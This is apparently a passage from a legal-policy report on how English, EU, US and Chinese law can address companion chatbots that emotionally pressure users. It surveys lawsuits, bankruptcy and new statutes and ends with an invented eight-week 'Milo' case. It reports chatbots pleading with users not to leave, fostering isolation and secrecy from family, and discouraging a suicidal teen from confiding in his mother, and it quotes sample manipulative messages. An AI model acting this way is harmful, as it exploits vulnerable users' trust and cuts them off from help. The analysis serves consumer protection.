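Suppose a companion says "Please don't leave, I need you!" to a man who downloaded the free app that afternoon. The company has little power over him, since he has confided almost nothing and could switch to another app in a minute. The plea had little effect on newcomers in the Harvard experiment. He hasn't spent any money, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision, so staying a little longer might count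 as one. A regulator would still struggle to show that the plea had significantly impaired his freedom.

Suppose a woman has talked to her companion every night for a year, and it makes the same plea when she tries to cancel her subscription. The company holds her confidences and decides whether she ever hears from the companion again, which looks much more like a position of power. Cancelling is plainly a transactional decision. The case is stronger if the companion also mentions her recent divorce, because a court must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune. The evidence that such a plea changes what people decide is weak, because the published experiments tested strangers who had nothing to cancel.

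The directive and the British Act also each list practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion that says it will cease to exist unless the user renews comes very close to this. It is uncertain whether the ban covers such a statement, because the companion is not the trader and has no job, but legislators evidently thought that appeals to pity could distort a purchase badly enough to ban them outright.

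Aggressive-practice rules suit the available evidence better than harassment law does. The test concerns the average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group whom the trader could foresee harming, so a regulator could rely on an audit of test accounts. The rules also don't require a pattern. In UPC Magyarország (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer could be an unfair practice. But persistence makes it easier to call a practice aggressive.

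The Competition and Markets Authority, the main British regulator in this area, can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. It does not appear to have used this power against a companion chatbot.

### Distress that falls short of illness

A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting damage of a kind that courts compensate. English manufacturers have owed a duty to the people who use their products since 1932. A chatbot provider that could foresee physical injury would find it hard to deny that it owed one too. It is less certain whether a provider owes a duty over what its chatbot says, and a judge would have to reason from the closest earlier cases.

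Suicide does not necessarily defeat such a claim. In Corr v IBC Vehicles (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the death of an employee who developed severe depression after a factory accident and killed himself about six years later. An English family in the Raines' position could rely on that decision, but would still have to prove that the chatbot made a real contribution to the death.

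Users who are miserable but not ill are in a much worse position. In Reilly v Merseyside Regional Health Authority (1994), a couple visiting their new grandchild spent more than an hour trapped in a crowded hospital lift, afraid and struggling to breathe. They received no compensation because neither had suffered a physical injury or a recognised psychiatric illness. Judges draw the line there because distress is so common and so hard to verify that compensating it could allow a lawsuit over almost any careless act.

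This rule excludes most of the harm from chatbots that researchers have measured. Sadness at logging off is not an illness, and neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists dependency on a chatbot as a disorder. A user could win a negligence claim if the relationship left her clinically depressed, but not because she had stopped seeing her friends. Negligence law does not compensate the loss of freedom that Stark considered the central wrong in coercive control unless it makes the victim ill.

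A paying user may have a stronger claim in contract. English courts normally refuse damages for disappointment there too, but since the 1970s they have made an exception for contracts whose purpose is pleasure or peace of mind, such as a holiday booking. A subscription to a companion chatbot meant to comfort its user fits that description fairly well. The user would still have to show that the company broke a promise or failed to use reasonable care, and the damages would be modest.

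### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she does not have to prove carelessness. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", and it is unclear whether that term includes an app running on a company's servers.

A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, but not ordinary distress. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, which would matter a great deal to parents who cannot get their child's chat logs.

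In May 2025 an American judge, Anne Conway, let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character Technologies go ahead. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in it, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app".

The line between expression and design defect is hard to apply to emotional pressure. A character's request that a 14-year-old stay loyal to her is expression, but an app's tendency to produce possessive sentences for 14-year-olds is arguably a design defect. Evidence from many users would help a claimant prove such a tendency.

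The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway was not persuaded at that stage, finding, according to Futurism, that they "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did dismiss the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the nearest thing in American law to a claim for emotional abuse. Futurism notes that such a claim is hard to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died. A living user would avoid that difficulty but would have to show that the chatbot's conduct was outrageous, a standard that clingy behavior rarely meets.

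Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that it had supplied Character Technologies with essential technology and computing, and Conway held that this could make Google liable both as a component maker and for aiding the harm.

### Settlements and new suits

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, Google and the app's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), before a jury heard the case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as settlements "in principle". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's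 suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

Conway's ruling is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, and other courts don't have to follow it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such interim victories might give plaintiffs false hope. The settlements don't show whether he was right, since companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones, especially when a child has died.

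The Raines' suit against OpenAI also combines product liability and negligence claims. OpenAI argues in part that Adam broke its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. The case does not seem to have reached a verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

Other lawsuits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

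### Attorneys general and other regulators

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders the day after the Garcia settlement became public. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

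Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of a "pattern of unfair, deceptive, unconscionable, and unlawful conduct". The pattern here is the company's treatment of Kentucky's consumers in general, not repeated pressure on one person. The complaint alleges that the app encourages isolation and psychological manipulation, but three of its five counts concern data or privacy, where the state has more definite rules to enforce.

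Coleman's evidence of what the founders knew also concerns the product. Both worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google held back over safety concerns, then left to build something similar. The complaint quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". This evidence doesn't establish that he expected any particular child to come to harm, but a consumer protection case doesn't require proof of that.

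Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each affected user as one violation, the company would owe $20 million for 10,000 users. The penalty would then rise directly with the number of users affected, unlike damages in a private suit about one child.

Florida has brought consumer-protection claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The judge ruled on which court should hear the claims, not on their merits.

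The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Replika in January 2025. They alleged that its maker, Luka, used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and encouraged them to become emotionally dependent. Consumer groups filed another FTC complaint that June about chatbots posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms.

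Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, but the agency has no duty to act on it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI but not Luka, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The orders were part of a study, not a prosecution.

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. But in a 1980 policy statement, it wrote that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough. An FTC complaint about dependency therefore faces much the same obstacle as a negligence claim in England, so lawyers have good reason to emphasise false advertising instead.

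The one substantial penalty against Replika came from Italy. The country's data protection authority blocked the app from using Italians' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, giving users an inadequate privacy notice and failing to check ages. Luka could have corrected all three violations without changing the companion's needy behavior.

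None of the main actions rests on a single conversation:

| Action | Legal basis | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Product liability, negligence | One boy's history, which his mother blames on the app's design |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Product liability, negligence | One boy's history, which his parents blame on design and instructions |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Consumer protection, privacy | The product's design, marketing and use of data |
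| FTC complaint about Replika | Unfair and deceptive practices | The product's marketing and design |
| Italian fine on Luka | Data protection | The company's use of data and lack of age checks |

To win damages, a private plaintiff must show both a defect in the app's design and a history of use that led to injury. Regulators can challenge the design without an injured user, but they have had most success with rules unrelated to emotional pressure.

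### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Such a filing normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws, but they must seek payment through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

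Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. Their investigation had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also pointed out that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors' access because they were voluntary. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

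The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which Harrison Dupré identifies as a vehicle of the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid over $32 million for the app, its AI models and the brand. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of under-18s would not transfer, although those of teenagers who gave a false birth date presumably would. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

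According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would be responsible for what the characters say once it owns them. But if the court approves those terms, a user whom a character threatened or isolated before the sale would probably have to seek compensation from what is left of the old company, while the character and its record of their conversations would pass to the buyer.

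## Laws written for companion chatbots

Whoever buys Character.AI's characters will have to follow laws that did not exist when the app launched. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve American states had passed by 1 September 2026. Nine of the twelve take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter laws, and the European Union, China and Britain have adopted or proposed their own rules.

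Legislators have tried regulating what a provider discloses, single harmful outputs, named manipulative techniques, and the relationship as it develops. The choice matters because a chatbot can wear a user down with hundreds of messages that are each harmless and legal, even if the provider discloses everything.

### Reminders, crisis protocols and illegal content

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. WSHU (2025) reported that companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer those users to a crisis service, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law covers users of every age.

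California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator also needs a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* adds that when the operator knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

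Under either law, a chatbot could beg an adult every night for a year not to leave. The reminders would do little to stop this, because attached users already know that the companion is software, and Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI at well under three hours.

Crisis protocols address a more serious danger, but each covers only one kind of message. A referral rule would have required ChatGPT to direct Adam Raine to help, which OpenAI says it did, but would not have covered ChatGPT's advice not to confide in his mother.

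Britain's plans also concentrate on content. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users share content with one another, which leaves out some chatbots that only talk to one person at a time. In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules protect adults as well as children, but it isn't illegal for a chatbot to plead with a user to stay. The Act's priority offences include controlling or coercive behaviour, which depends on a pattern, but a chatbot's messages would rarely amount to that offence because it requires the two parties to be partners or relatives.

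### Naming the tactic

Several state laws taking effect in 2027 describe the tactics themselves. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the most precise wording on how a chatbot may respond when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" and other attempts "to arouse guilt or sympathy".

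Oregon's clause plainly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!", the tactic that looks most like abuse. It probably doesn't cover the "one more thing" hook from the Harvard experiment, which has the best evidence of working, because that hook arouses curiosity instead of guilt.

Oregon also revived an idea that California had dropped from SB 243. Operators must take reasonable measures against delivering rewards or affirmations "on a variable schedule or otherwise" to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent. The words "or otherwise" are important because most companions are steadily warm, and a ban on unpredictable rewards alone would miss them. The clause also refers to a system of rewards, so a run of individually harmless compliments could violate it. But the system must have the purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximising use, which an outsider would struggle to prove without the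 company's internal documents.

Another Oregon clause, oddly drafted, requires operators to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user. A defendant could argue that a needy message from an obvious chatbot deceives nobody and so falls outside the clause.

Washington's law is broader. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version that first passed the House, lists outputs designed to promote "isolation from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the AI companion chatbot" and similar dependence, as well as encouraging minors to withhold information from parents. The Senate then amended the bill. According to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the enacted list includes excessive praise, mimicking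 romance, and prompting the user to return for emotional support. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* confirms that it also includes simulated guilt and the promotion of isolation.

The word "designed" in the House text could cause trouble. Character.AI's characters told J.F. that his parents didn't sound like people who cared, but quite possibly nobody had designed them to say that. A lawyer would have to argue that a company designs whatever its training and personas predictably produce.

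California avoids that word in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of a long list of things to a child. They include:

- discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or an appropriate adult
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
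- claiming to understand the child because of a "special or unique relationship"
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- helping the child to hide their use.

The first item fits the replies that discouraged Adam Raine and J.F. from letting their families find out. A remark that parents are "way too protective" would probably fall outside it, because the remark doesn't discourage any particular disclosure.

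Most of these duties concern how a company runs its product, which makes patterns relevant, though the drafters may not have intended this. A single plea for a user to stay doesn't prove that an operator failed to take reasonable measures, but the operator would find it much harder to claim it had taken them if an audit found such pleas in a large share of farewells. Repetition with one child also matters, because praise can become excessive and reliance can grow even when each message would seem acceptable on its own.

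Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut instead bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model is capable of producing a guilt trip, so a court that read the test literally could keep nearly every companion away from minors. A court that asked what the company actually expected might require very little.

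None of these lists protects adults as such. The laws also differ on when a company must treat someone as a child. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that Washington's rules for minors apply if the operator "knows" the user's age, while Oregon's apply if the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor. Washington's rules also apply to chatbots aimed at minors. A 15-year-old who gives a false birth date and then complains about his geometry teacher is better protected in Oregon, because the complaint suggests his age.

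Oregon lets users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and Washington also allows private suits. In California, a child can sue under Adam's Law for actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. A teenager who has only drifted away from his friends would have no claim under Adam's Law or in negligence. Public prosecutors do not have to meet that requirement and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

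### California's limits on time and memory

Adam's Law also regulates a child's relationship with the chatbot. By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits apply whether or not any message is manipulative, so they could also slow the growth of dependency that develops without manipulation.

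Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of harm to children, including severe emotional harm, and take measures to reduce it. Independent auditors will check compliance from 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Dedicated companion apps typically earn far less than that, so the audits will at first mainly cover large companies such as OpenAI.

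For six months, California may have weaker rules for children than it has now. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, presumably from 1 January 2027, when new Californian statutes would usually take effect, but its main replacements don't start until 1 July.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. A feature is unsafe if, "at any point" in an interaction, it does one of the following:

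1. suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. presents outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals
4. flatters the user
5. raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to a prompt
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
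7. deceives minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy about the chats, self-isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults
11. puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
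12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, so it covers ChatGPT whether or not users treat it as a friend. It exempts customer service systems, research or technical tools that cannot discuss anything else, and a business's internal systems.

An operator may provide the twelve features only to users it has verified are adults. It can accept a user's claim to be under 18, but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer at least one method of checking age that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Adults therefore get the children's version until they pass a check. After that they have no protection, and the companion may again plead with them, even if they are lonely.

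Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek damages, repayment of profits, the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each reply separately, the penalties for 40 flattering replies could reach $1 million.

This law does not require proof of a pattern. It forbids so many ordinary messages that a chatbot in a manipulative relationship with a user would break it almost at once. The Replika chatbot that told a user "you always have me" was encouraging her to meet people. If she had been a child, the message would still have broken the law because it implied a personal relationship.

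It is less clear whether one accidental reply is enough to break the law. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, considers this uncertain. The words "at any point" suggest that a single output is enough. But the law prohibits design *features*, and a company could argue that something its chatbot did once in a million conversations is not a feature.

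The rule on memory is the hardest to defend as drafted. Brinsa cites the Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what she said about the allergy to warn her. California avoids this problem because its default ban on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety. The evidence for restricting memory is also weak, since memory made no difference to adults' emotional or social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

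### Significant harm in Europe

The EU's AI Act protects adults too, but sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

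A reply that dissuades a suicidal boy from telling his family could well cause significant harm, while a plea that keeps someone chatting a little longer falls far short of it. Cases between these are harder, such as that of a woman who has gradually given up her friends. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include harm that accumulates over time in their discussion of people's vulnerabilities, so a regulator could in principle rely on a series of individually harmless messages. It would still have to link those messages to a distorted decision and a serious result.

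The European Commission proposed a more direct rule on 17 September 2026. Under Article 14 of its KIDS Act, providers of companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Nobody would have to show that a particular child had been harmed. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and promises always to be there. Each message is innocuous, but over months they could teach her to rely on the companion instead of on people. Article 14 is close to a pattern-based standard, and it is the only one of the Western texts that makes dependency itself the test.

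The proposal would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. That exemption is awkward because dependency takes time to appear and many companion apps come from small companies. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, which is one source of the behaviour the article is meant to prevent.

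The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on the text. If they keep the wording, providers will have to work out when attachment becomes dependency, a question researchers have not settled. A child who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening may be attached to it and still be healthy.

### China's rules on dependence

China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI began as a draft published in December 2025 by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The draft covered adults and regulated the relationship between user and chatbot more extensively than the American laws do. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the app would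 have to suggest a break. Emotional companions would also have to let users leave easily and without obstruction.

Under the draft, a provider had to monitor the user's condition over time, so it could not excuse itself by showing that each message was harmless. This requires surveillance, because the company has to analyse a user's most private conversations to judge whether she depends too much on her companion. A Chinese company may also have to share what it holds with the state. The rule on design goals is also weak, because a model trained to win approval can learn to foster dependence without anyone setting that goal.

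### Critics and their answers

The most persistent complaint is that the laws are vague. Ambrose (2026) objects to "nebulous definitions of 'harm'" and to a narrative of online addiction carried over from social media in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, DC. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of her for confiding something, which could be encouragement or illegal flattery.

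Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements based on concrete product features". Its criticism of open-ended rules is fair when applied to New York's rules on flattery and opinions, but much less fair when applied to Oregon's clause on goodbyes. A rule against guilt trips at the end of a chat comes close to meeting that standard, because a regulator could check compliance with an audit like Harvard's. "Emotional dependency" is harder to test but nearer to the harm that worries people.

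A second complaint is that the laws differ from state to state. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and calls the result "increasingly fragmented". A company that meets California's standard of reasonable measures, backed by an assessment and an audit, could still break New York's law if its chatbot complimented a user. If the company built one product to meet the strictest rules, New York's law would in effect determine how its chatbot talks to children in other states, such as Ohio.

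Congress could replace the patchwork with a national law, but has done little so far. JCOTS argues against waiting, citing the history of social media, where companies' voluntary promises mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed intervention. It accepts that evidence linking particular design features to harm across the population is still limited, and recommends laws that target design, require transparency and come up for review. This approach seems reasonable for rules that produce information, such as audits and incident reports. It is less convincing for a sweeping ban, which is hard to relax once companies have rebuilt their products around it.

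Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warns that New York's law could restrict children's access to tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. It also raises First Amendment concerns, which the Garcia settlement left unresolved. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized an earlier draft on similar grounds and asked legislators to let the first companion law work before adding another. Legislators did drop that draft's provision for private lawsuits. But the first law doesn't address guilt or isolation, so waiting would have shown only how well companies deliver reminders and crisis referrals.

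Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, answered the opposition by pointing to deaths like Adam Raine's. The Assembly passed it unanimously. Jim Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Deaths like Raine's are a good reason to forbid a chatbot from telling a child to keep secrets from adults, but they are little help in deciding whether a maths-tutoring chatbot should be allowed to offer an opinion.

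Nobody knows how much comfort children would lose, because the trials in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness tested adults, and JCOTS finds the research on minors limited. ITIF prefers device settings that identify a child, better parental controls, digital literacy and more research, though Ambrose agrees that recent suicides show a clear need for effective rules. Adam's Law already uses age signals from devices and gives parents control of the settings, so California and its critics are closer than the argument suggests. They disagree about time limits and flattery, which Ambrose thinks legislators should not regulate.

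Some campaigners think the laws protect too few people. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked Washington legislators to apply the bill's ban on manipulation to everyone because "many adults are vulnerable too". JCOTS agrees that adults have been harmed. It attributes some states' focus on minors to a White House executive order that discouraged state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. The American rules on emotional pressure therefore protect children, although most research on it has studied adults.

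| Law | What it mainly regulates | Could harmless messages together break it? | Are adults protected? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Disclosure and crisis referrals | No | Yes | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and suicide content | No | Yes, with extra rules for known minors | January 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Named techniques | Yes, as a system of rewards | Only by disclosure and crisis rules | 2027 |
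| Washington HB 2225 | Named techniques | Possibly, for example as excessive praise | Only by disclosure and crisis rules | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Harmful interactions the bot is capable of | Unclear | Not by this rule | 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Named techniques, time and memory | Yes, if they encourage reliance | Only if the operator doesn't determine age | Main duties July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Twelve features | Seldom needed, since one message may be enough | Only until they pass an age check | January 2027 |
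| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation causing significant harm | In principle | Yes | February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Design likely to create dependency | Yes | No | Proposed September 2026 |
| China, December 2025 draft | Dependence and design goals | Yes | Yes | Rules followed in 2026 |
| UK plan | Illegal content | Only if they amount to an offence | Yes | Announced February 2026 |

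## Writing a pattern-based standard for chatbots

Anyone adapting a coercive control offence to companion chatbots has to decide whose conduct counts, how much harm is enough and what the company should have known. An invented case helps illustrate the consequences of those decisions.

### Eight weeks with Milo

Hannah is 34 and has moved to a new city for work. Her sister Ruth lives two hours away, and a colleague has persuaded her to join a choir. She subscribes to a companion app and calls her companion Milo. In eight weeks Milo sends her about 2,000 messages, mostly about recipes, television and her day. Five of them are these:

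- Week 1, after she talks about her grandmother: "I'll remember that. Tell me the rest tomorrow?"
- Week 3, after Ruth teases her about the app: "Ruth doesn't always get you, does she? I'm glad you told me."
- Week 4, when she is tired and has choir that evening: "You don't owe anyone your evening. Stay in and we'll watch something."
- Week 6, when she says good night early: "Already? I was looking forward to tonight. Sleep well, though."
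- Week 8, when she wonders whether to tell Ruth how low she has felt: "Maybe wait until you feel stronger. You can always tell me."

A good friend could send any one of these messages. By the end of week eight, Hannah has missed choir five times running and phones Ruth once a fortnight instead of twice a week. She says she is happy and that Milo is the best thing about the move. Milo has also encouraged her twice to ring Ruth, which the company's lawyers would certainly cite in its defence.

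### The same messages under three rules

A regulator applying a rule that judges each message separately would find that the company had done nothing wrong, because none of Milo's messages is illegal or threatening and none would do much harm alone. To prohibit these messages, the rule would have to forbid ordinary friendliness, as New York's new law largely does for children.

The English and Scottish offences let a court read the five messages together. To adapt either one, a drafter would have to remove the requirement of a personal relationship, treat Milo's messages as the company's conduct, and test the company's state of mind instead of Milo's. An English-style test would then require actual serious distress, though carelessness by the company would be enough. Under a Scottish-style test, harm would only have to be likely, but the company must have acted with intention or recklessness.

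| Version of the facts | Rule on single outputs | English-style test | Scottish-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah is content, and nobody has warned the company | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach |
| Hannah is content, and the company has ignored an audit that found this pattern | No breach | No breach | Possible breach |
| Hannah is too distressed to work, and nobody has warned the company | No breach | Possible breach | Probably no breach |
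| Hannah is too distressed to work, and the company has ignored the audit | No breach | Probable breach | Probable breach |

Each test is stricter in one respect. The English-style test doesn't protect a user who has lost touch with people and doesn't mind. The Scottish-style test can protect her if a court accepts that five mild messages were likely to cause psychological harm, but a company that was merely careless would not be liable under it.

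A standard for chatbots could combine the more protective half of each, applying when harm was likely and the company ought to have known. This would be a harsh basis for imprisoning someone but a reasonable one for ordering a company to change its product.

The definition of harm also needs to cover more than distress. Teo and colleagues argue that the law deals well with "one-shot" harms, whose cause is easy to trace, but badly with harms that build up over time. If the wrong in coercive control is a loss of liberty, as Stark thought, the definition could include cases where the product contributed to a user losing substantial contact with other people or becoming substantially less willing to seek help. Hannah's five missed rehearsals would then be relevant even though she is cheerful about them.

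### Tactics and effects

The drafter could list forbidden tactics or write an open clause that bars chatbots from controlling their users. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents assist with manipulation in relationships, suggests what the list might contain. It uses coercive control theory to label outputs for isolation, secrecy, surveillance, restriction of autonomy and dependency. Milo's remark about Ruth might count as isolation, and the advice to wait as secrecy. Another label, based on research into persuasion, covers gradual escalation, which nobody could recognise from one message.

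A closed list makes clear to companies what to avoid, but leaves them free to use any tactic it omits. A company barred from using guilt trips could switch to curiosity hooks, which De Freitas and colleagues found more effective. An open clause covers unlisted tactics, but developers can't easily build a product around the instruction "do not control people".

The Scottish approach of listing effects is a good compromise. A chatbot standard could cover conduct likely to cut users off from other people, discourage them from seeking help or make leaving needlessly hard. It could then list specific tactics only as examples. Dependency alone should not be enough to breach the standard.

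### One user or many

A standard that requires repetition with the same person would miss some of the worst products. Suppose a companion discourages contact with relatives in 2% of its replies to messages that mention one. A user who sends five such messages a week would be discouraged about once every ten weeks, which is too rare to be much of a course of conduct. But across 100,000 such users, the companion would send about 10,000 of these replies a week.

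Requiring a pattern across users would fail people in Hannah's position if Milo turned out to be unusual. The standard should therefore require a user seeking compensation to show repetition only in her own conversations, and allow a regulator to act on the product's behaviour across many accounts.

In either case, the court's choice of comparison matters. Five bad messages out of 2,000 is a quarter of one per cent, but most of the others were about unrelated topics such as pasta. It is fairer to compare the five with Milo's other replies about Ruth and the choir, including the two that encouraged Hannah to phone.

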